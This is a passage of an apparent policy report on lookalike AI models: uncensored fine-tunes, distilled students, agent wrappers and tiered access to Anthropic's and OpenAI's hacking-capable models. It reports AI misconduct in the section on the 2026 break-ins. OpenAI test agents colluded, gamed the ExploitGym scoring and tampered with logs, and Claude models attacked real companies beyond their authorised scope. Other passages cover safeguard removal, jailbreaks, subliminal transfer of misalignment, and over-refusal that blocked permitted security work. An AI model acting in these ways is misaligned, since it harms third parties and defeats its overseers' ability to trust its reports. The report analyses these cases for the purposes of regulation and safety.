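An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a similar total of 11,598 "uncensored" models in August 2025. The 7% increase between the two surveys may understate the growth, because the earlier one used a broader definition. It included models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which people had downloaded more than 19 million times. Another count, from September 2025, found 8,608.

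The monthly figures in the 10a Labs survey are a better guide to growth. Uploaders produced about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the work became popular, and about 338 a month after that. Before the tool, the work required some knowledge of language models' internals. The number of people doing it rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

### Why copies defeat a recall

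Nobody can recall an open-weight model the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty car, because anyone can pass the file on, as Hadley notes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). A car manufacturer knows roughly how many cars it sold, and each car is in one place. Deleting a model's original upload stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect copies on other people's computers or other websites.

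Compressed copies make this worse. Quantisation lets them run on ordinary laptops, and each original has an average of 2.4 such copies, usually posted by someone else. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had also spread to at least one of five other platforms. A search for files identical to a banned model would miss its compressed copies, because quantisation changes the stored numbers.

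Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so Hugging Face could slow the spread of new copies by dealing with a few accounts, though it couldn't retrieve the old ones. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from the site, along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that versions of them still circulate elsewhere.

Closing such accounts would also remove many harmless models. Compressing other people's models is a normal service, and Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of developers who do it. Another of the three accounts had published more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which were in the 10a Labs count. Removing them all would delete about 70 other models for each one without safeguards.

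### How much risk does a fine-tune add?

Most fine-tunes are presumably harmless. The 12,360 uploads are about 0.6% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face. The share among chat models must be higher, since the two million include image and speech models, but is probably still small. Fine-tuning is also the main way for a small firm to get a model suited to its work. A law firm can't afford to train a large model from scratch, but it may well be able to afford a few thousand examples of legal drafting and a few hours of computing. A rule that treated each fine-tune as a new and suspect product would burden firms like this the most.

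Some fine-tunes are safer than their source. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public models derived from two small chat models, Llama and Qwen. The Llama group lost an average of 4.9 points on safety, while the Qwen group gained 0.7. The Llama figure is somewhat misleading because it includes a raw model from before Meta's safety training. Without that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points.

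Of the remaining 11 models across both groups, three were safer than the chat model they were compared with, five were worse by about 3 points or less, and three were worse by 6 to 14 points. These proportions don't describe fine-tunes in general, because the sample is small and Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe models. A safer model also isn't always an improvement, since the Qwen model that gained most on safety, 18 points, did 30 points worse on a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

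The models' names were a poor guide to how much their safety scores changed. A buyer choosing by name would have avoided a Llama model whose name indicates that its refusals have been removed, but that model lost only 1.9 points on safety, while a Qwen model for programmers lost 13.5.

Removing safeguards on purpose doesn't prove bad intent. Security researchers may need a model that will discuss how attacks work. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could have had legitimate or harmful uses.

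The added risk also depends on what people could get anyway. If the original model already answers most dangerous requests, a fine-tune that answers all of them adds little. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, one of the original models, Ministral-8B, complied with 24% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. The gap in risk within pair A is therefore widest when the original developer has done good safety work and the model is capable enough to give useful answers.

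Recent open-weight models are capable, but their safeguards are uneven. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, assessed it soon after. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and describes its performance on safeguards and security as mixed. CAISI and its British counterpart then tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws). For requests to develop exploits, removing the safeguards may change little, and most of the added risk came with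 the release of the weights.

GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, seems to have had more safeguards to lose. In September, Anthropic found that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its safeguards were removed. In separate tests, it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but the finding is consistent with the results for older models.

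Modified versions of these models are easy to find. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed in July, and that by November it also hosted versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 that their uploaders advertised as unrestricted. Hugging Face's rules ban models designed for breaking into computers or writing malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive hacking. Another version without safeguards from the same uploader, which didn't mention hacking in its name, was still available in November.

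## What does a distilled model inherit from the model it was trained on?

A distilled model inherits much of its teacher's skill at the tasks it was trained on, but less at other tasks. It learns the teacher's refusals only if its training data includes examples of them. A fine-tuned model keeps most of what the original learned because it starts from the original's weights, whereas a distilled model usually starts from different weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs.

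### Two ways to learn from a teacher

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one. In the older form of distillation, the student model learns to match the teacher model's probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. From an ordinary training text, the student would learn only that the next word was Canberra, but the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that such probabilities contain far more information than the correct answer alone.

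The smaller probabilities can be so small that the student learns little from them. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) therefore evens them out with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 2 would turn the example into about 69%, 21% and 10%. Training then reduces a single number, the loss, which *Knowledge Distillation for Singing Voice Detection* (2020) writes in this form:

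loss = (1 − λ) × error on the true answer + λ × τ² × KL(teacher, student)

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. λ sets how much the teacher counts relative to the true answer. Raising the temperature, τ, weakens the teacher's influence on training by a factor of about τ², so the formula multiplies by τ² to restore it.

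This method needs the teacher's probabilities. A developer has them for its own models, and anyone can get them from an open-weight model, but companies that sell access to closed models mostly send customers text. Outsiders therefore use the second form of distillation. They send the teacher many prompts, save the answers, discard the bad ones and fine-tune the student on the rest. The most valuable answers include the reasoning that the teacher writes out before its final answer, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result.

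### Capability without the compute

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six students. It made the students by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. DeepSeek's report on R1 gives these scores for the teacher, three of the students and OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
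|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, which takes more compute than imitation. After more than 10,000 training steps, that version scored 47% on the maths test, compared with 72.6% for the version trained to imitate R1.

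Imitation took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student saw each one twice, the fine-tuning took 6 × (32 × 10^9 parameters) × (8 × 10^9 tokens), or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba had used more than 2,000 times as much to train the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens. A regulator who applied the compute formula to the model before and after distillation would get about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP both times. An early version of New York's frontier-model law explicitly covered distilled models, but lawmakers later dropped the clause.

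Distillation didn't replace the first stage of training, though. By the same formula, training the Qwen model had taken about as much compute as training the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek used little compute to add a skill to a model that another developer had already trained.

### Where students fall short

The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at maths but did much worse at science and programming. Its science score wasn't far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A buyer who compared the two models on maths alone would greatly overestimate the student's ability in the other subjects.

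Gudibande and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023, when they fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and they closed little or none of the performance gap on tasks that the training data hardly covered.

By contrast, Anthropic says in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that distillation from a frontier model can help a student model reach dangerous biological or hacking capabilities, even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. Its explanation is that general reasoning ability helps with nearly every task. Anthropic doesn't publish the data behind this claim.

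Both findings could be right. Gudibande and colleagues trained small students on short answers, whereas developers now collect long reasoning. A student can't learn facts about viruses from answers about software, but it may learn to reason better about facts it already has. The R1 students' results fit this explanation. They all trained on the same examples, but the larger ones, which presumably already knew more science, scored much higher on the science test. If this explanation is right, the danger from a student depends heavily on the model its maker started with, and a small student's success in one subject is weak evidence of what a large one can do.

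### Do safeguards pass over?

A distilled model doesn't inherit its teacher's filters or monitoring, since they run on the teacher's servers. It could learn to refuse requests, but only if its training data includes refusals. Someone collecting answers to programming questions will get few refusals and would probably discard them as failed answers.

In the experiment described in the previous section, Cao and colleagues found that training on Alpaca or Code-Alpaca weakened refusals in 36 of 42 runs. An OpenAI model wrote the answers in both datasets, so this was a simple kind of distillation. The students failed to gain the teacher's safeguards and lost some of their own. The teacher may not have been the cause, because training on Dolly, a dataset written by people, did similar damage.

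In 2025, Zhou and colleagues found that the R1 students were also less safe than the safety-trained models they came from. CAISI, the US testing body, examined DeepSeek's own models that year. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for US models. If DeepSeek trained its models on American models' answers, as US agencies allege, they didn't acquire the American models' resistance to misuse.

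Anthropic said in February 2026 that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September that safeguards "do not transfer". The earlier wording fits the evidence better, because a developer can include refusals in the training data or add refusal training afterwards. Z.ai appears to have given GLM-5.3 some safeguards.

The teacher's safeguards can still limit what a student learns. According to Anthropic, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) tried to collect Claude Fable's answers to hacking problems before releasing GLM-5.3. It gave up because Fable's filters spoiled the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. So one developer's filters may offer little protection if a rival sells similar capabilities with weaker filters.

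### Do hidden traits pass over?

A student can also pick up a trait that nobody can see in its training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't just numbers and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the sequences. This student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

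The researchers then used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They filtered its number sequences again, this time also removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step towards any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. That can change the student's behaviour on unrelated subjects. If the starting weights differ, the same numbers have no such connection to a liking for owls.

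It is less clear how general the effect is. Researchers have also found it in the small open-weight models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

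Hidden traits are therefore a bigger concern when a company distils one version of its own model into another than when it copies a rival's model. Checking the training text wouldn't be enough to rule them out. Traits that are visible in the text, such as a habit of flattering the user, can presumably pass to any student model.

### Distillation without permission

Most large developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The disputes concern companies that train on a rival's answers without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was reporting much larger numbers:

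| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought saved conversations from data vendors, which would let it train on Claude's answers without having an account.

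In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI made a similar complaint about an operation that began in early July and got OpenAI's models to reproduce their hidden reasoning. OpenAI has since made this harder. In its internal tests, such attacks succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

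Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. It says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, and that DeepSeek did the same to selected users of coding tools. If this is true, two different models were on sale under one name. An evaluator who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might have been testing Claude without knowing it, and could be sure of testing Kimi only by downloading its weights.

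US agencies have adopted the companies' case and gone further. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies advise American developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. That would create another lookalike, because a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would unknowingly pay for a worse product.

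### What outsiders can prove

Anthropic can see who sent a request and what Claude answered. It traced accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is good evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, although nobody outside Anthropic can check most of it.

Showing that a company trained on the answers is harder, because the training happens on the company's own computers. Anthropic sometimes saw part of the process, and says SenseTime used Claude to write the software for distillation and to monitor training runs. Even then, showing how much the answers improved a model would require training it again without them. An outsider can look for similar phrasing or shared mistakes, but two models may share those because they learned from the same websites.

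Public evidence settles little about whether Moonshot drew on Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July that it had. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 in June, so the gap was longer than 15 days, but still only weeks. That makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but it could have added some of them late in training, which is when DeepSeek's student models learned from R1.

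Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new architecture, as 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Dean Ball of OpenAI criticized K3 but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. These statements don't rule out a smaller contribution from Claude. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who said the claims lacked evidence. Two months later, OpenAI linked Moonshot to its own distillation case, again without hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

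The agencies' report also has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later updates to DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

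All the companies involved have a stake in this dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies, which often release their weights for free. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. Moonshot and DeepSeek want credit for their own research. Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's complaint with the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle authors' copyright claims. Some critics see the complaint as inconsistent for that reason, but this doesn't affect whether distilled models are dangerous.

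Government tests can measure the abilities of a model suspected of being distilled without establishing where those abilities came from. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts that model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Digital Today reports that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and found performance similar to GPT-5's. A company might reach that level by distilling GPT-5 or by doing its own research about eight months behind the leading developers.

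## How can the same weights be both a low-risk and a high-risk product?

A language model only produces text, so the harm it can do depends on how the text is used and who is allowed to request it. The same weights carry more risk when an agent wrapper turns the text into commands, or when a company relaxes the safeguards for some customers.

### What a wrapper adds

An agent wrapper has several parts, and each brings its own risk.

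| Part | What it adds | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A browser, a command line or other programs | Mistakes become actions, and web pages can contain instructions planted by an attacker |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys to the user's accounts | The agent can do whatever the account's owner can, including pay and delete |
| Memory | Notes that last from one session to the next | An error or a planted instruction can affect later tasks |
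| A loop | Many steps in a row without a person | Rare failures add up, and nobody is there to stop them |
| Many copies | Parallel work on one task | Copies can repeat a mistake or share a way round a restriction |

The effect of the loop is easy to underestimate. If a model takes a harmful step with probability p, and the steps are independent, then over n steps

chance of at least one harmful step = 1 − (1 − p)^n

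Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, and can ignore that answer. An agent that takes 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of doing something harmful, and at least one of a hundred such agents is almost certain to. Real failures tend to cluster in particular situations, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the scale.

A better wrapper can also make a model more capable. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published scientific results from the original code. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers behind the benchmark, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the researchers' own wrapper and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's wrapper for programmers. The Claude Code score rose to 95% after the researchers corrected grading errors by hand. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did worse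 in Claude Code than in the researchers' wrapper, so a wrapper that helps one model may not help another.

Wrappers can affect refusals too. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, found that models which refused harmful requests in a chat often complied when they controlled a web browser. Those models are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to work as agents. But the finding is a reason not to assume that the results of a refusal test in a chat window also hold for the agent.

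OpenAI takes wrappers into account when it rates risk. Its *Safety overview* (2026) rates the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the company's top level, and explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about Dots, its always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety report. Astra in a chat window and a Dot are an example of pair C (a chatbot and an agent on the same weights).

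Other agent makers publish much less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, most of which ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The makers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Some makers may run tests without publishing them, but a buyer can't tell which ones do.

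A safety report on the model doesn't fill this gap, because the developer doesn't know what tools a customer will add. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells customers that approval to use its hacking models "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". It advises them to check every sensitive action before the agent takes it, keep logs, and block actions whenever the checking system is down.

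### The break-ins of 2026

Several incidents in 2026, all during tests of hacking ability, show how much a model's surroundings matter. For these tests, developers normally switch off the safeguards that would block hacking.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to beSpacific (2026), which republished the opening of their report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task.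 They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, The Decoder reported. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack.

Anthropic's cases had a simpler cause, a configuration mistake. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude's task in each test was to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but the mistake had left it connected. A later search found a fourth case, from January.

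Anthropic describes the four cases in a follow-up assessment:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
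- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation. It has since changed its mind. When its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the target was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most re-runs. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

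A separate case also counts against blaming everything on the configuration mistake. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given it internet access.

At the launch in June, before these incidents, Anthropic reported that its assessment of Mythos 5 had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and it expected the same of Fable 5. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, in which the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Both results can be right, because the earlier assessment had never included a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real.

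Such failures are also hard to find by sampling. The three incidents disclosed in July came from six runs, found by searching about 141,000 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. That is about one in 23,500, so an inspector who read a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed all six.

These cases are weaker evidence about everyday agents, because the developers had told the models to hack something and had removed the relevant safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also tested its safeguards against the three main incidents and found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked all of them. A different monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. Anthropic ran these checks on its own products after the fact, but they suggest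 that Fable 5's filters would have stopped the attacks on real companies that the same weights carried out as Mythos 5.

### What separates Fable from Mythos

Fable and Mythos (pair D) differ only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

On Fable 5.2, filters block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that weaker models answer instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. So a customer who asks Fable several questions may get answers from three models. Anthropic tells users when a weaker model answers.

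To get Mythos for security work, customers usually have to join a programme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
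| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every level bans some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Pogorelec notes that business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. A customer who can only scan code can do much less with the model than one who can ask it anything, so here the wrapper reduces the risk.

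OpenAI also has several levels of access, but it changes the weights for the top one. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reported that ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack for a published software flaw, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote it. The trusted version refused to try the attack on a live target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

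The first two are one model with different safeguards, as in pair D. GPT-5.5-Cyber is closer to pair A (a chat model and a fine-tune of it that no longer refuses), except that the developer made the fine-tune and chooses who gets it. OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and that it didn't intend the model to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

That had changed by August. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, offered two levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Daybreak Blue gave customers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level hacking safeguards, and Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI said it built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol but trained it to refuse less and to be better at finding unknown flaws and developing attacks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6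 Cyber* (2026) describes it as an Astra model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) says the company trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets, presumably partly because of what happened in July.

The companies' different approaches affect how well test results for one product apply to another. An evaluator who has measured what Mythos can do with its filters off also knows what Fable could do if its filters failed. Test results for GPT-5.6 Sol are a less reliable guide to GPT-5.6-Cyber, because Cyber's extra training may have changed more than what it refuses to do.

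### How the tiers can fail

People can trick the filters. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Later in June, a different jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

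The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable would resist a new one. Attackers can also try again after a failure. Anthropic keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, with few exceptions, partly to spot repeated attempts.

The wrong person can also get into a higher tier. An individual can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and a description of their work. Organisations must state that they have certain security measures, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days, but Anthropic mostly takes their word for it. A criminal who steals an approved user's login gets that user's version of the model. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived access keys.

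An approved company could unintentionally give people Anthropic hasn't approved access to Mythos by building a public chatbot on it. Anthropic therefore requires separate permission to serve customers, and doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

If someone stole the weights, the separation between the tiers would no longer apply, because Fable's filters run on Anthropic's servers. The thief would have a model closer to Mythos than to Fable, whichever product the copy came from.

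The opposite failure, blocking legitimate work, is probably more common. Anthropic acknowledges that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic's rules allow people to test their own systems, so this looks like a false alarm, although the developer didn't say which Claude model he used.

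This is only one person's experience, but Axios also reported that many security professionals were running into high refusal rates. False alarms reduce safety if they push people towards models with weaker safeguards and no monitoring. Anthropic has been reducing them. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only in November, so it has had little time to check this.

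### One name, several products

Buyers and regulators usually identify a model by its name, but one name can cover more than one product. At the launch of Mythos 5, Anthropic planned to give security partners a version without the hacking filters, and biologists a version without the biology filters but with the hacking filters. A report that Mythos 5 had passed a test would need to state which version the tester used.

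The model name in a customer's request may not identify which model the customer gets, either. OpenAI lets software ask for a model by an alias, a general name that points to a particular version. That version can change and depends on the customer's level of access, so two companies could send identical requests and reach different models.

Developers also update products without renaming them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days, keeping the name GPT-4o throughout. Products can also change by accident. For several weeks in August and September 2025, software faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

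The seller of an open-weight model is often not its developer. Many companies run such models on their own servers and charge for access. A host can save money by quantising the model or substituting a smaller one, and the customer sees only the answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measured how often hosted models differ from the originals. It covered 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. A language model's answers vary at random, so one odd reply doesn't show that a hosted model differs. The researchers therefore collected many answers to the same prompts from each service, and many more from Meta's published weights, which they ran on their own computers. In a statistical test, the two sets differed by more than chance would explain for 11 of the 31 services.

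The test can't show why the answers differed. A host might have quantised the model, used different settings or made a mistake, and different answers don't necessarily mean different risk. The test also misses some changes. When the researchers altered models themselves, it typically had about a 77% chance of detecting the alteration. The data are from the summer of 2024, so the share may be different today. But the method is cheap, and a regulator could use it to check whether a host is selling the model that an evaluator tested. It doesn't work for closed models such as Claude, because outsiders have no original to compare with.

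### Does the model set the ceiling?

One could reasonably argue that regulators should ignore these differences and regulate only models. A wrapper can't give a model much skill that it lacks. Earlier Claude models, for example, struggled with *Pokémon* despite elaborate helper software. So a regulator could test the weights with the safeguards off and the best available tools, and treat the result as the most that any product based on them could do. This would be much easier than regulating products, because there are far fewer frontier models.

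The break-ins partly support this view. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The wrapper was the same, so the improvement came from the models. Such an improvement carries over, at least in part, to every product that uses the model, while a fix to one wrapper protects only that wrapper's users.

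Nobody can measure the ceiling without a wrapper, and the best wrapper may not exist yet. A regulator who tested Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with the researchers' software would have put the ceiling at 42%, but the same weights soon scored 78%. A test of a single agent might also miss what a group can do. Anthropic found no coordination in its four cases, where agents worked alone, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks were different, but a ceiling measured on one agent may be too low for 1,200 working together.

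A ceiling is also a poor guide to what a company may sell. Fable and Mythos have the same ceiling, so a rule based on it would have to treat them alike. Depending on the limit it set, the rule would either keep Fable off the market, however well its filters worked, or let Anthropic sell Mythos to anyone.

The argument for regulating only the model is much stronger when the weights are public. Nobody can make people who run their own copies accept a filter, a customer check or a limit on tools, and any of them can add the best wrapper available. Somebody will probably build the most dangerous product that the model makes possible.

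## Which lookalikes does EU law catch, and which slip through?

The EU's AI Act sorts AI models mainly by training compute, and the products people build from them mainly by what they are for. It treats Anthropic's Fable and Mythos (pair D) as a single model, so it covers both versions despite their different safeguards. It almost never applies to an outsider who fine-tunes away a model's refusals (pair A). Whether it covers distilled models and agents (pairs B and C) depends on who made them and what they are for.

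### Models by compute, systems by purpose

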